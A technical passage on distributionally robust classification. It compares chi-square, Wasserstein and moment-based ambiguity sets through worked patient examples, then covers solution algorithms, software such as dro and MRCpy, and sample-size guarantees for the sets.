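All of these results take the distance as given and hold even when it makes no sense for the data. Consider black-and-white images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and a "1" drawn as a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixel values by 1, a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$. Adding a bar of eight pixels at the top turns the digit into a "7" but moves the image a distance of only $\sqrt8\approx2.8$. If the adversary can move each image a distance of up to 3, it can turn the "1" into a "7" and keep the label "1", but it cannot shift the stroke by one pixel. The learner then has to call the altered image a "1" and a genuine "7" of the same shape a "7", which no classifier can do. It also gets no protection against the one-pixel shift, which leaves the digit unchanged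 and which a new scanner might well produce.

A smaller budget avoids the contradiction but excludes the shift by an even wider margin. If distance is measured by the largest change in any pixel, a budget of 0.3 excludes both the bar and the shift and allows only faint changes in shade. That may be the right set against someone who tampers with images imperceptibly, but it covers little of the variation that comes from other scanners or other handwriting.

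For medical records, the effect of a given radius depends on the units of measurement. A glucose level of 1 millimole per litre is about 18 milligrams per decilitre, so a radius that allows a change of one unit allows a change about 18 times larger when glucose is recorded in millimoles per litre. Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation removes the units, but it assumes that a typical difference in age arises as easily as a typical difference in glucose.

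Categories have no natural distance between them. If the clinic codes blood groups A, B, AB and O as 1 to 4, changing a patient's group from A to O counts as a move three times as long as changing it from A to B, for no medical reason. Giving each group its own 0-or-1 column makes all the groups equally far apart. But the penalty formula for linear classifiers then includes impossible patients, such as one with a value of 30 in the column for group A, so it overstates the worst-case loss.

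If every change costs 1, whatever its size, the transport cost equals the total variation distance, as Peyré proves, and the ball no longer distinguishes nearby patients from distant ones. More generally, when there are finitely many possible inputs, the Wasserstein distance of order 1 is at least the total variation distance times the smallest gap between two points, and at most the total variation distance times the largest gap. The closer these two gaps are in size, the less the geometry matters. With mixed data, the designer also has to decide, without a formula, how many years of age a change of blood group is equivalent to.

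One solution is to measure distance between features, such as the outputs of a network's last layer, instead of between raw inputs. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues do this with kernel features, which also lets them train non-linear classifiers with the methods for linear ones. The adversary can then move a feature vector to a point that no real input maps to, so they treat the resulting problem as a conservative approximation to the one on the original inputs.

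Better features do not help with a change in the mix of patients. If a hospital's share of patients over 80 doubles, no individual patient has changed, but a transport plan has to turn younger patients into older ones, and the Wasserstein distance counts every year of age difference. Reweighting describes this change more naturally. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) combines reweighting and moving data in a single transport problem.

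## One sample under all three sets, worked with numbers

Suppose a linear classifier labels 100 patients with known diagnoses as ill or healthy. Each patient has a signed distance from the decision boundary, positive if the label is right and negative if it is wrong. A patient exactly on the boundary counts as an error. Ten patients are at −0.25, thirty at 0.25 and sixty at 1, so the training error is 10% and the mean signed distance is $(-2.5+7.5+60)/100=0.65$. The classifier stays fixed for now, and the adversary looks for the population in each ambiguity set on which the classifier errs most often.

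### The worst-case errors

**Chi-square ball, radius 0.25.** Kuhn and colleagues give a formula that makes this radius easier to interpret. Take any quantity, square the change in its mean between two distributions, and divide by its variance under the reference distribution. The chi-square divergence is the largest value this ratio can take. A radius of 0.25 therefore lets the adversary shift any mean by at most half a standard deviation. The error indicator, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, has mean 0.10 and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.3$, so the worst-case error is

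$$0.10+0.5\times0.3=0.25.$$

The adversary reaches this value by multiplying each misclassified patient's weight by 2.5 and every other patient's by 5/6. This uses the whole budget, since $0.1\times1.5^2+0.9\times(1/6)^2=0.25$.

**Wasserstein ball, budget 0.05.** Labels cannot change. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) uses its title phrase for the worst-case error under this restriction. Each patient carries 1/100 of the probability, so moving one of the thirty nearest correctly classified patients a distance of 0.25 to the boundary uses $0.25/100=0.0025$ of the budget. The adversary can therefore move 20 of them, which with the ten existing errors gives a worst-case error of 0.30. The dual confirms that no other plan does better. With multiplier $\lambda=4$, no crossing brings a net gain, and the bound is $4\times0.05+0.10=0.30$.

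**Mean signed distance only.** Let the moment set contain every population whose signed distances lie between −1 and 1 and have a mean within 0.05 of 0.65. The adversary puts 40% of patients on the boundary and 60% at 1, which lowers the mean to 0.60, the minimum allowed. Markov's inequality shows that no population in the set has a higher error rate. If $s$ is the signed distance, $1-s$ is never negative and is at least 1 for every error, so the error rate cannot exceed the mean of $1-s$, which is at most 0.40. The adversary puts nobody on the far side of the boundary because a badly misclassified patient lowers the mean more than a borderline one without adding more to the error rate.

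**Mean signed distance and error rate.** Adding the error indicator as a second feature, also with a tolerance of 0.05, restricts the error rate to between 0.05 and 0.15, so the worst case is 0.15. The adversary can reach it by placing 15% of patients on the boundary and the rest at about 0.76, which keeps the mean at 0.65. The constraint on the mean therefore no longer affects the worst case. But the new feature describes only this classifier's errors, so its interval gives little information about the error rate of another classifier, or of one chosen because it did well on these 100 patients.

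The sets also contain favourable populations, and for a moment set the lower bound of Mazuelas and colleagues gives the lowest possible error. With the mean alone, that error is 0, since every patient could lie at 0.65. The two balls also allow an error of 0. Reweighting the sample to remove all ten errors requires a chi-square divergence of 0.11, and moving them just across the boundary uses little more than 0.025 of the transport budget. Only the moment set with the error indicator rules out an error of 0, with a lower bound of 0.05.

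### What changes each number

The table repeats the calculation for altered samples, with the same radii and tolerances.

| Sample | Chi-square ball | Wasserstein ball | Mean distance | Mean distance and error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| All distances and the support multiplied by ten | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.355 | 0.15 |
| Thirty patients moved from 0.25 to 0.5, sixty from 1 to 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
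| Sixty patients moved from 1 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Ten errors moved from −0.25 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Multiplying every distance by ten does not change the chi-square result, because the number of errors is the same. Each crossing now uses 0.025 units of the transport budget, so the Wasserstein adversary can make only two. The support now runs from −10 to 10 and the mean must be at least 6.45, so the mean-only adversary can put 35.5% of patients on the boundary and the rest at 10. If the distances are multiplied by a factor $c\ge1$, the Wasserstein result is $0.10+0.20/c$ and the mean-only result is $0.35+0.05/c$. As $c$ grows, the Wasserstein result approaches the training error of 0.10 and the mean-only result approaches 0.35.

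The second row describes patients who really are better separated, while the transport budget and the tolerance on the mean stay the same. A change of units would multiply the budget and tolerance by ten as well, and all the results would be the same as the original ones.

In the third row, the thirty correctly classified patients closest to the boundary move further from it and the other sixty move closer, which keeps the mean at 0.65. Only the Wasserstein result changes. In the fourth row, the sixty distant patients move closer to the boundary but stay further from it than the thirty that the Wasserstein adversary uses. The mean falls to 0.50, so only the mean-only result changes.

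The last row has no training errors, so the chi-square result is 0. The Wasserstein adversary can still move 20 patients to the boundary, for a worst-case error of 0.20. This equals the radius divided by the margin, $0.05/0.25$. Ho-Nguyen and Wright give this formula for very small radii. It holds for a larger radius here because forty patients lie at the smallest distance. When the other patients lie further from the boundary than the nearest one, the ratio is only an upper bound.

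### Why the totals do not rank the sets

The order of the results in the first row follows from the radii, which are in different units. The chi-square radius is a pure number, the transport budget is a distance, and the tolerance on the error rate is a share of patients. A chi-square radius of 1, a transport budget of 0.075 and a tolerance of 0.05 on the mean distance would all give a worst-case error of 0.40 on the original sample. With all distances ten times larger, the same three choices give 0.40, 0.13 and 0.355. Matching the sets on one sample therefore does not match them on another. The most important difference between the sets is which property of the sample each responds to: the number of errors for the chi-square ball, the distances of the patients closest to the boundary for the Wasserstein ball, and the averages on the designer's list for the moment set.

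One comparison in the table does hold generally. The mean-only result can never be smaller than the Wasserstein result, because the transport budget and the tolerance on the mean signed distance are both distances of 0.05. Moving patients by 0.05 on average cannot change their mean signed distance by more than 0.05, so the worst population in the Wasserstein set also belongs to the mean-only set.

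All these results use the 0-1 loss. With the hinge loss and a score equal to the signed distance, the worst-case loss over the chi-square ball does depend on the distances. It is 0.575 for the original sample and about 0.52 for the third row, although the average hinge loss is 0.35 in both.

Le and colleagues prove that, for Wasserstein balls, only the 0-1 loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as the worst-case error does, up to multiplying the loss by a positive constant and adding an amount that depends only on the label. For a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, they show that at every positive radius a classifier with a worst-case error close to 1 can rank above one with a worst-case error of 0.

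The hinge loss can produce a milder reversal. Suppose a second classifier gets 95 patients right at a distance of 1 and five wrong at −9. At a budget of 0.05, its worst-case error is 0.10, against 0.30 for the original classifier. But its average hinge loss is 0.50, and the Wasserstein penalty for a weight vector of length 1 adds 0.05. The total is 0.55, against 0.40 for the original, and rescaling the weights cannot lower either total. Minimising the worst-case hinge loss therefore selects the original classifier, although its worst-case error is three times as high.

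### When the learner may choose any rule

So far the classifier was fixed. Now the learner can choose any rule, including one that memorises the sample. At the clinic where 70% of patients are healthy and 30% are ill, this rule labels a patient ill only if their test results exactly match those of an ill patient in the sample. Suppose results vary continuously and no two patients in the sample have the same results. The rule then makes no training errors.

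Its worst-case error over a chi-square ball around the sample is therefore 0. Over a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius, the worst-case error is at least 0.30, because changing an ill patient's results slightly makes the rule classify the patient as healthy. Over a moment set that constrains only the shares of the two diagnoses, it is 1, because the adversary can give every healthy patient the exact results of some ill patient in the sample and every ill patient results that the sample does not contain.

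#### Reweighting needs a restricted model family

Any two rules that agree on the training inputs have the same worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball around the sample, even if they disagree about every other patient. A sensible rule therefore cannot have a lower worst-case risk than the memorising one. The same is true with surrogate losses, which are also evaluated only at the training inputs. Predictions for new patients have to be linked to those for old ones in some other way, such as by restricting the model family to linear classifiers. If no rule in the family fits every patient in the sample, the adversary's weights also affect the result.

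A large neural network can fit nearly any sample, so in practice it behaves much like an unrestricted rule. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied a reweighting set in which the adversary chooses the shares of predefined groups. One task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, with four groups defined by hair colour and sex. With standard settings, ordinary and robust training both fitted at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, and both had a test accuracy of 41.1% on the worst group. The researchers then made the penalty on the squared weights a thousand times larger, so that neither network could fit the sample perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was then 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with robust training, and average accuracy was 95.8% and 93.5% respectively.

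Their results on bird photographs fit the argument less well. Under standard settings, both networks classified every training image correctly, yet robust training raised test accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9%. Networks that fit the training images perfectly can still differ on other images, and the weights used during training can influence which network results.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, identify conditions under which even that influence disappears. Consider a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. With weights $q_i$ and step size $\eta$, each step is

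$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters, whatever the weights. If these inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of the parameter vectors that such steps can reach from the starting point fits all the examples. Any reweighting that drives the training loss to zero therefore converges to the same vector as ordinary training.

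Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, training with fixed weights that balance the two digits, and robust training over the two groups all converged to the same parameters. They prove similar results for very wide neural networks and for classification. They also show that regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to lower training performance substantially, which agrees with the hair-colour experiment.

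#### A Wasserstein ball makes distances matter

Consider two training patients with different diagnoses whose test results lie a distance $D$ apart. Any rule that classifies both correctly must switch diagnosis somewhere on the line between them. Their distances to the nearest error therefore add up to at most $D$, so at least one of them is no more than $D/2$. The margin of any rule is thus at most half the distance between the closest such pair in the sample.

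The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new patient the diagnosis of the most similar training patient, attains this limit. Ho-Nguyen and Wright's result that a small enough radius selects the largest margin holds for any class of classifiers, so it applies here. Among rules with no training errors, the nearest-neighbour rule is one of the best and the memorising rule, with a margin of zero, is the worst.

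In *Distributionally Robust Weighted k-Nearest Neighbors*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2020) reach a related conclusion for randomised rules and larger radii. They put a separate Wasserstein ball around the training examples of each class and let the adversary move probability only between training inputs. The adversary does best by making the classes overlap as much as the radii allow, and a convex program of finite size finds these worst-case distributions. At each training input, the learner then compares the probabilities that the classes' worst-case distributions assign to it. Zhu and colleagues prove that a nearest-neighbour rule weighted by these probabilities has the same worst-case risk as the best randomised rule.

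A training example can thus count towards a class other than its own if examples of that class lie close by. Because the adversary in this version uses only the training inputs, the worst-case risk depends only on the rule's predictions at those inputs. Extending the rule to new patients by nearest neighbour is reasonable, but other extensions have the same worst-case risk.

#### A moment set builds the rule from the features

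With a moment set, the adversary can place patients anywhere, so the objective constrains the rule at every possible input. Mazuelas and colleagues compare their solution with the representer theorem for kernel methods, under which ERM over a ball of kernel functions yields a combination of $n$ functions, one for each training example. The minimax risk classifier instead uses $m$ coefficients, one for each feature, regardless of $n$.

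Two samples that yield the same estimated averages and tolerances therefore yield the same minimax problem, even if they have no patient in common. Two patients with the same feature values receive the same label probabilities, however far apart their raw test results are. And if a feature records whether a reading exceeds 5, patients with readings of 4.99 and 5.01 can receive different diagnoses, even though a Wasserstein adversary could turn one into the other by moving the reading only 0.02. The learner may choose any rule, but the designer's choice of features determines the form of the rule it ends up with.

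## Computing the classifier

With a moment set, the learner finds only $m$ coefficients, but the objective contains $\varphi(\mu)$, a maximum over every input and every group of labels. With an f-divergence ball, the objective is an average over the training examples, with two extra multipliers. With a Wasserstein ball, the objective is also an average, but each example requires a separate search for the point to which the adversary would move it. These differences determine which classifiers a standard solver can find exactly and which can only be approximated.

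### The linear programme for a moment set

In practice, learners evaluate $\varphi$ at the $n$ training inputs instead of at every possible input. If each coefficient is split into a positive and a negative part, $\mu=\mu^+-\mu^-$, the L1 penalty becomes linear. Writing $\nu$ for the maximum then gives a linear programme:

$$\min_{\mu^+,\,\mu^-\ge0,\ \nu}\ 1-\tau^\top(\mu^+-\mu^-)+\lambda^\top(\mu^++\mu^-)+\nu$$

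$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\sum_{y\in C}\Phi(x_i,y)^\top(\mu^+-\mu^-)-1}{|C|}\le\nu\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every non-empty group } C.$$

The optimization problem has $2m+1$ variables and $n(2^k-1)$ constraints. The number of constraints is proportional to the number of examples $n$ and roughly doubles with each extra class. With 1,000 examples, there are 3,000 constraints for two classes, 1,023,000 for ten and about a billion for twenty. With the same 1,000 examples, ten classes and 4,000 features, storing one number per constraint and feature takes about 33 gigabytes.

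Fortunately, finding the constraint that a given $\mu$ violates most does not require checking all $2^k-1$ groups. Among groups of the same size, the one with the highest scores has the largest left-hand side. The learner can therefore sort the labels by score and check only the top one, the top two and so on. If $\psi$ is the value for the top $j-1$ labels and $v_j$ is the next score, the new value is

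$$\frac{(j-1)\psi+v_j}{j},$$

which is higher than $\psi$ only if $v_j$ is. Once a label fails to raise the value, no later label can. With scores of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.5, the top label alone gives −0.1, the top two give 0.25 and all three give 0, so the search ends with the top two. For ten classes, this means at most 10 groups per input instead of 1,023. The sort takes on the order of $k\log k$ steps per input once the scores are known.

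### Adding constraints and features as needed

At the solution, only a few constraints hold with equality, and the L1 penalty sets many coefficients to zero. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez, 2025) uses both facts in an algorithm that starts with a small selection of constraints and features, solves the resulting programme, adds any constraints and features the solution shows to be missing, and repeats.

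The algorithm finds missing constraints by sorting, and missing features from the dual of the small programme, which is the adversary's problem. The adversary assigns probabilities to pairs of an input and a group $C$ of labels, and treats the labels within each group as equally likely. The best guess among $|C|$ equally likely labels is wrong with probability $1-1/|C|$, and the adversary maximises the average of this error probability while keeping the averages of the selected features within their intervals. If the resulting distribution violates the interval of an unselected feature, the algorithm adds that feature.

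An unfinished run can err in either direction. With constraints missing, the adversary has too few options and the computed minimax risk is too low. With features missing, the adversary has too much freedom and the computed risk is too high. If $\epsilon_1$ is the largest violation among the constraints, $\epsilon_2$ the largest among the feature intervals, and $R^*$ and $\mu^*$ the exact minimax risk and coefficients, the computed risk lies between

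$$R^*-\epsilon_1\quad\text{and}\quad R^*+\epsilon_2\|\mu^*\|_1.$$

Adding $\epsilon_1$ to the computed value therefore gives a safe error bound from an unfinished run. Bondugula and colleagues stopped their experiments at thresholds of 0.01 for constraints and 0.00001 for features, and added at most 400 of each per round. Where they could also solve the full programme, its value differed from the computed one by 0.002 or less on average.

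The following times are in seconds. The subgradient method is an older alternative.

| Dataset | Examples | Classes | Subgradient method | Constraint and column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar | 17,898 | 2 | 250 | 7.2 |
| Yearbook | 37,921 | 2 | 620 | 38 |
| RCV1 (text) | 20,242 | 2 | 36,000 | 8,100 |
| Satellite | 6,435 | 6 | 430 | 74 |
| Dry bean | 13,611 | 7 | 2,500 | 42 |
| MNIST (digits) | 70,000 | 10 | 180,000 | 2,500 |
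| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 60,000 | 100 | no solution | 97,000 |

The new algorithm was 7 to 13 times faster than giving the solver the whole linear programme on four two-class datasets with many examples, but only about 3 times faster on two text datasets with tens of thousands of features. The paper reports a multiclass speedup of around 100 times over the subgradient method, but the ratios in its own timings range from 6 to 72. Training on text is still slow, and the minimax risk classifier took about 39 hours on a text dataset with 1.36 million features. On RCV1, a support vector machine with an L1 penalty, trained by a similar constraint-generation method, took 250 seconds. CIFAR-100 took 27 hours, but a full list of its constraints would have had about $10^{30}$ entries per image.

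### Subgradients and the trouble with a maximum

A subgradient replaces the gradient at points where a convex function has a kink. For the minimax objective, it is the sum of three vectors: $-\tau$, the tolerances $\lambda$ with the signs of the coefficients, and the feature vector of the constraint that attains the maximum. Each step moves $\mu$ a little in the direction opposite to the subgradient. Most of the computation goes into finding the maximum, which takes about $pm$ multiplications per step for a list of $p$ constraints.

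Mazuelas and colleagues avoid most of this work by updating all the constraint values from the previous step instead of recomputing them, using products they calculate once at the start. The only part of the update that still requires work for each feature depends on the signs of the coefficients, and few signs change between steps. In their accelerated method, which adds momentum to the steps, about one coefficient in a thousand changed sign at each step, compared with one in ten for the basic method. The shortcut reduced the running time per step by more than 90% without changing the result.

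The method needs a product for every pair of constraints. With 1,000 examples, that means 9 million products for two classes but about $10^{12}$ for ten, which take up about 8 terabytes. The method therefore suits problems with few classes.

Neither method can use the stochastic gradients that reduce the computation in ordinary training. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the examples' gradients, so the gradient on a random mini-batch is correct on average, but this is not true for a maximum. Suppose that one of 1,000 inputs has a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0. A mini-batch of ten contains that input 1% of the time, so the average maximum over mini-batches is 0.01 instead of 1. The other 99% of steps give the learner no information about the input that determines the maximum. Fixing the inputs to those in the sample allows stochastic gradients again, but loses the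 bound on the error.

### Searching a sample of the inputs

Replacing all possible inputs with a sample takes options away from the adversary, so the computed minimax risk can only fall. Mazuelas and colleagues bound the resulting error for $s$ inputs drawn independently from the true distribution. Suppose that no feature exceeds $B$ in absolute value and that the moment set contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the classifier's true error exceeds the computed risk by at most $\varepsilon_s(2B\|\mu\|_1+1)$, where

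$$\varepsilon_s=6k\sqrt{\frac{4+k(m+1)\log s+\log(k/\delta)}{s}}.$$

For two classes, 1,000 features, 1,000 inputs and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon_s$ is about 45, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 70 billion inputs. The theorem shows that the approximation works with enough inputs, but it does not justify using a training set of ordinary size.

The evidence for that is experimental. The researchers estimated feature averages from 500 training examples and compared small random subsets of inputs with the full sets, which had 48,842 inputs in one dataset and 17,898 in another. As the subset grew, the classifier's error and both risk bounds quickly approached their values for the full set. These datasets have only 14 and 8 measurements per example, so the result may not hold for images, where a sample covers far less of the space of possible inputs.

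### f-divergence balls and biased mini-batches

The number of classes causes no special difficulty for an f-divergence ball. Training a linear classifier with $D$ coefficients involves $D+2$ unknowns, which are the coefficients and the two multipliers. The problem is convex whenever each example's loss is convex in the coefficients.

The divergence determines the kind of solver needed. Capping the weights and using the hinge loss gives a linear programme. The chi-square divergence requires a conic programme, which extends linear programming with constraints such as a limit on the length of a vector. The Kullback-Leibler divergence requires constraints that involve exponentials, which several conic solvers also accept. Each programme needs only a few extra variables and constraints per example.

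For a neural network the problem is no longer convex, but the gradient is still simple. The learner computes every example's loss, finds the adversary's weights and takes the weighted sum of the examples' gradients. However, each step requires a pass through the whole dataset, because each weight depends on all the losses.

Letting the adversary reweight only a mini-batch takes less computation but biases the estimate of the worst-case risk. Suppose the four patients have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4, and the weight ratios are capped at 4. The adversary can put all the weight on the last patient, so the worst-case risk is 1.4. In a mini-batch of two or three, it can put all the weight on the patient with the largest loss in that batch. The worst-case risk then averages 0.83 over all possible mini-batches of two and 1.125 over those of three. The bias is downwards for every f-divergence,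 because choosing the multipliers separately for each mini-batch gives a lower value on average than choosing them once for the whole sample.

There are several ways to deal with this:

- The learner can treat $\eta$ and $\lambda$ as parameters of the model and update them along with the rest. The objective is then an ordinary average, so mini-batch gradients are unbiased, but they can be very noisy. With a cap of 100, about 99% of the examples contribute nothing to the gradient of the model, and the rest count 100 times.
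- With a Kullback-Leibler ball and a fixed $\lambda$, the learner can drop the logarithm and minimise the average of $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, which has the same solution. This is also an average. But at $\lambda=1$, an example with a loss of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a loss of 0, so a few examples can dominate the training.
- A multilevel estimator starts from the gradient on a small mini-batch and adds a random correction. It occasionally draws a larger batch, subtracts the average gradient of the batch's two halves from the gradient of the whole, and divides by the probability of having drawn that size. On average the corrections add up to the gradient for the largest batch size, at a small fraction of its cost.

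*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) explains that standard guarantees for stochastic gradients do not apply because of the same bias. For convex losses of limited slope, it gives methods for which the number of gradient evaluations needed does not depend on the sample size or the number of parameters, but grows in proportion to the size of the ambiguity set. These guarantees do not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the parameters.

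### Wasserstein balls for linear classifiers

If labels cannot change and inputs can take any value, a Wasserstein ball of order 1 only adds a norm penalty to the hinge or logistic loss. Any software for penalised linear classifiers can then solve the problem, including software that uses stochastic gradients.

If labels can change at a cost of $\kappa$, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a convex programme with one extra variable $s_i$ per example:

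$$\min_{\theta,\lambda,s}\ \lambda r+\frac1n\sum_i s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(m_i)\le s_i,\quad L(-m_i)-\kappa\lambda\le s_i,\quad \|\theta\|_*\le\lambda.$$

Here $m_i=y_i\theta^\top x_i$, and the steepest slope of $L$ is 1. The variable $s_i$ is at least the loss with the recorded label, and at least the loss with the opposite label minus the penalty for flipping the label. For the hinge loss, this gives $3n$ linear constraints plus the constraint on the norm. The problem is a linear programme if that norm is the L1 norm or the largest absolute weight, and a conic programme if it is the Euclidean norm. The logistic loss also leads to a conic programme.

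Limits on the inputs make the programme much larger. With the hinge loss, each example needs two more vectors of multipliers, one for each label, with an entry for every limit. If each of 50 measurements has a lower and an upper limit, 1,000 patients add 200,000 variables. With the logistic loss and bounded inputs, no finite convex programme of this kind is available, because finding the worst case requires maximising a curved convex function over a bounded region. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe that problem as intractable, although a decomposition algorithm by Luo and Mehrotra can address it.

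The number of constraints grows with the number of classes, but far more slowly than for a moment set. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel, 2026) uses the Crammer-Singer loss, which extends the hinge loss by comparing the true label's score with the highest score among the other labels. With $k$ classes, the programme has $k^2$ linear constraints per example, one for each pairing of a label the adversary might assign with a label the classifier might predict. For 1,000 examples and ten classes, that is 100,000 linear constraints, plus a norm constraint for each pair of classes.

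Hernandez and colleagues designed the method for industrial sites that cannot pool their data. Each site solves a programme for its own examples, a central server averages the resulting classifiers, and the sites solve again with a penalty for differing from the average. This procedure, the alternating direction method of multipliers, also divides one large programme into smaller ones.

The robust problem is much harder with the 0-1 loss. At small enough radii, the best robust linear classifier also makes the fewest possible training errors, so an efficient general method for the robust problem would also solve the NP-hard problem of minimizing training errors. Descent on the ramp loss is an option, but it is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

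### Neural networks and the penalised problem

For a neural network, the difficulty is the search within each example's term,

$$\sup_z\big\{\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)^q\big\}.$$

The loss can have many peaks around a training image, and gradient steps may stop at a low one, in which case the learner underestimates the worst-case loss.

One response is to solve an easier problem that overestimates it. *Moment Relaxations for Data-Driven Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) does this for losses that are polynomials in the data, or the largest of several polynomials. It replaces the search for a point with a search over lists of numbers that meet some of the conditions that the moments of a real distribution must meet. This is a semidefinite programme, a kind of convex problem whose variables form matrices. Under the paper's conditions, the solution's worst-case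 loss exceeds the best possible one by at most a constant times the radius, and the subproblems for different examples can be solved in parallel. The obstacle is the size of each subproblem, which with moments up to degree 4 has 1,001 variables for 10 measurements, about 316,000 for 50 and about 16 billion for the 784 pixels of a small image.

Sinha and co-authors take a different route, fixing $\lambda$ instead of the radius. Suppose that the cost is the squared Euclidean distance and that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. The penalty $\lambda\|x-x_i\|^2$ has a curvature of $2\lambda$ in every direction, and the loss can curve upwards by at most $M$. If

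$$2\lambda>M,$$

the difference is strictly concave. It then has a single peak, which gradient steps are certain to approach. The gradient for the network's parameters is just the ordinary gradient at the moved example, and the objective is an average over examples, so mini-batches are unbiased.

The condition limits how far examples can move. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so an example moves at most $G/(2\lambda)$, where $G$ is the steepest slope of the loss. The condition makes this distance less than $G/M$. For logistic regression with a weight vector of length 5, $G$ is 5 and $M$ is at most $25/4$, so the condition holds for $\lambda$ above 3.125 and no example moves further than 0.8. If a network has a larger $M$ relative to $G$, the condition allows only shorter moves. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs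 and leave positive ones unchanged, have kinks where the gradient jumps, so in general they have no finite $M$. The condition therefore requires a smooth activation function. For a smaller $\lambda$, the same training procedure still runs, but it becomes an approximate form of adversarial training.

According to *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), Wasserstein problems become computationally hard outside a limited range of losses and transport costs. Another approach, entropic smoothing, replaces the search for the single best destination with a log-sum-exp average over randomly drawn ones, so the learner only has to evaluate the loss at those points. This slightly changes the ambiguity set and introduces another mini-batch bias, because the logarithm of an average over few draws is too low on average.

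### Software

*DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents dro, a Python library that combines 14 robust formulations with 9 types of model, for a total of 79 methods. The formulations include Wasserstein balls, the main f-divergence balls and several hybrids. The library solves linear and kernel models as convex programmes through CVXPY, a modelling language for convex optimisation. It uses approximate methods for neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, for which Liu and colleagues note that only heuristic or approximate algorithms exist.

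The way a programme is written can affect computing time as much as its size does. Stating the constraints for all examples together instead of one by one, and using approximations for some sets, reduced the time for 10,000 examples from 32 to 2.3 seconds for a Kullback-Leibler ball and from 45 to 0.9 seconds for total variation. For a Wasserstein set that allows for outliers, the time fell from 2.8 hours to 2.4 minutes.

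Other packages are more specialised. *skwdro* (Vincent, Azizian and colleagues, 2026) covers only Wasserstein balls and relies on entropic smoothing. It can wrap an existing model written in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, and replace its loss with a robust one. MRCpy trains minimax risk classifiers and includes constraint generation and the subgradient method. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) comes with public code that divides the adversary's transport budget among the examples directly, as an alternative to general-purpose solvers such as Gurobi and MOSEK. The paper's tests use synthetic problems with piecewise quadratic losses.

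| Set | Loss | Model family | Problem class | Solver or software | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment set | 0-1 | Any rule | Linear programme | MRCpy with Gurobi | 70,000 images in 10 classes: 42 minutes; 60,000 in 100 classes: 27 hours |
| Moment set, inputs fixed | Adversarial zero-one | Linear in the features | Convex average with L1 penalty | Stochastic gradients | Similar to ordinary training |
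| Kullback-Leibler or total variation ball | Hinge or logistic | Linear | Convex programme | dro | 10,000 examples: 1 to 2 seconds |
| f-divergence ball | Cross-entropy | Neural network | Non-convex | dro with PyTorch | Mini-batches, with bias or extra noise |
| Wasserstein ball, order 1, labels fixed | Hinge or logistic | Linear | Convex average with norm penalty | Any penalised linear classifier | Similar to ordinary training |
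| Wasserstein ball, order 1, labels may flip | Hinge or logistic | Linear | Linear or conic programme | dro | 2 to 3 constraints per example |
| Wasserstein ball, order 1, labels may flip | Crammer-Singer | Linear, $k$ classes | Conic programme | Alternating direction method | $k^2$ constraints per example |
| Wasserstein ball, order 1 | 0-1 | Linear | Non-convex, NP-hard at small radii | Descent on the ramp loss | Simulated data |
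| Wasserstein penalty, order 2, fixed $\lambda$ | Smooth | Neural network | Concave search per example if $2\lambda>M$; non-convex training | Gradient steps in PyTorch | Mini-batches, with several extra gradient steps per example |

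## How large to make the set and what it then guarantees

An ambiguity set with 95% coverage bounds every classifier's true risk with at least 95% probability. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this guarantee depends on neither the loss nor the number of classifiers the learner can choose from. The set only has to be large enough to contain $p^*$ with the desired probability, but the size this takes differs greatly between the three kinds of set.

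### Intervals for a list of averages

A moment set contains $p^*$ exactly when every true feature average lies within its interval. Suppose each feature takes values between $-C$ and $C$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the mean of $n$ independent values misses the true average by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-nt^2/(2C^2)}$. With $D$ functions of the input and $k$ labels there are $kD$ averages, and the probability that at least one of them misses is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Setting that sum equal to $\delta$ gives the half-width that Mazuelas and colleagues derive for coverage of at least $1-\delta$:

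$$\lambda=C\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2kD/\delta)}{n}}.$$

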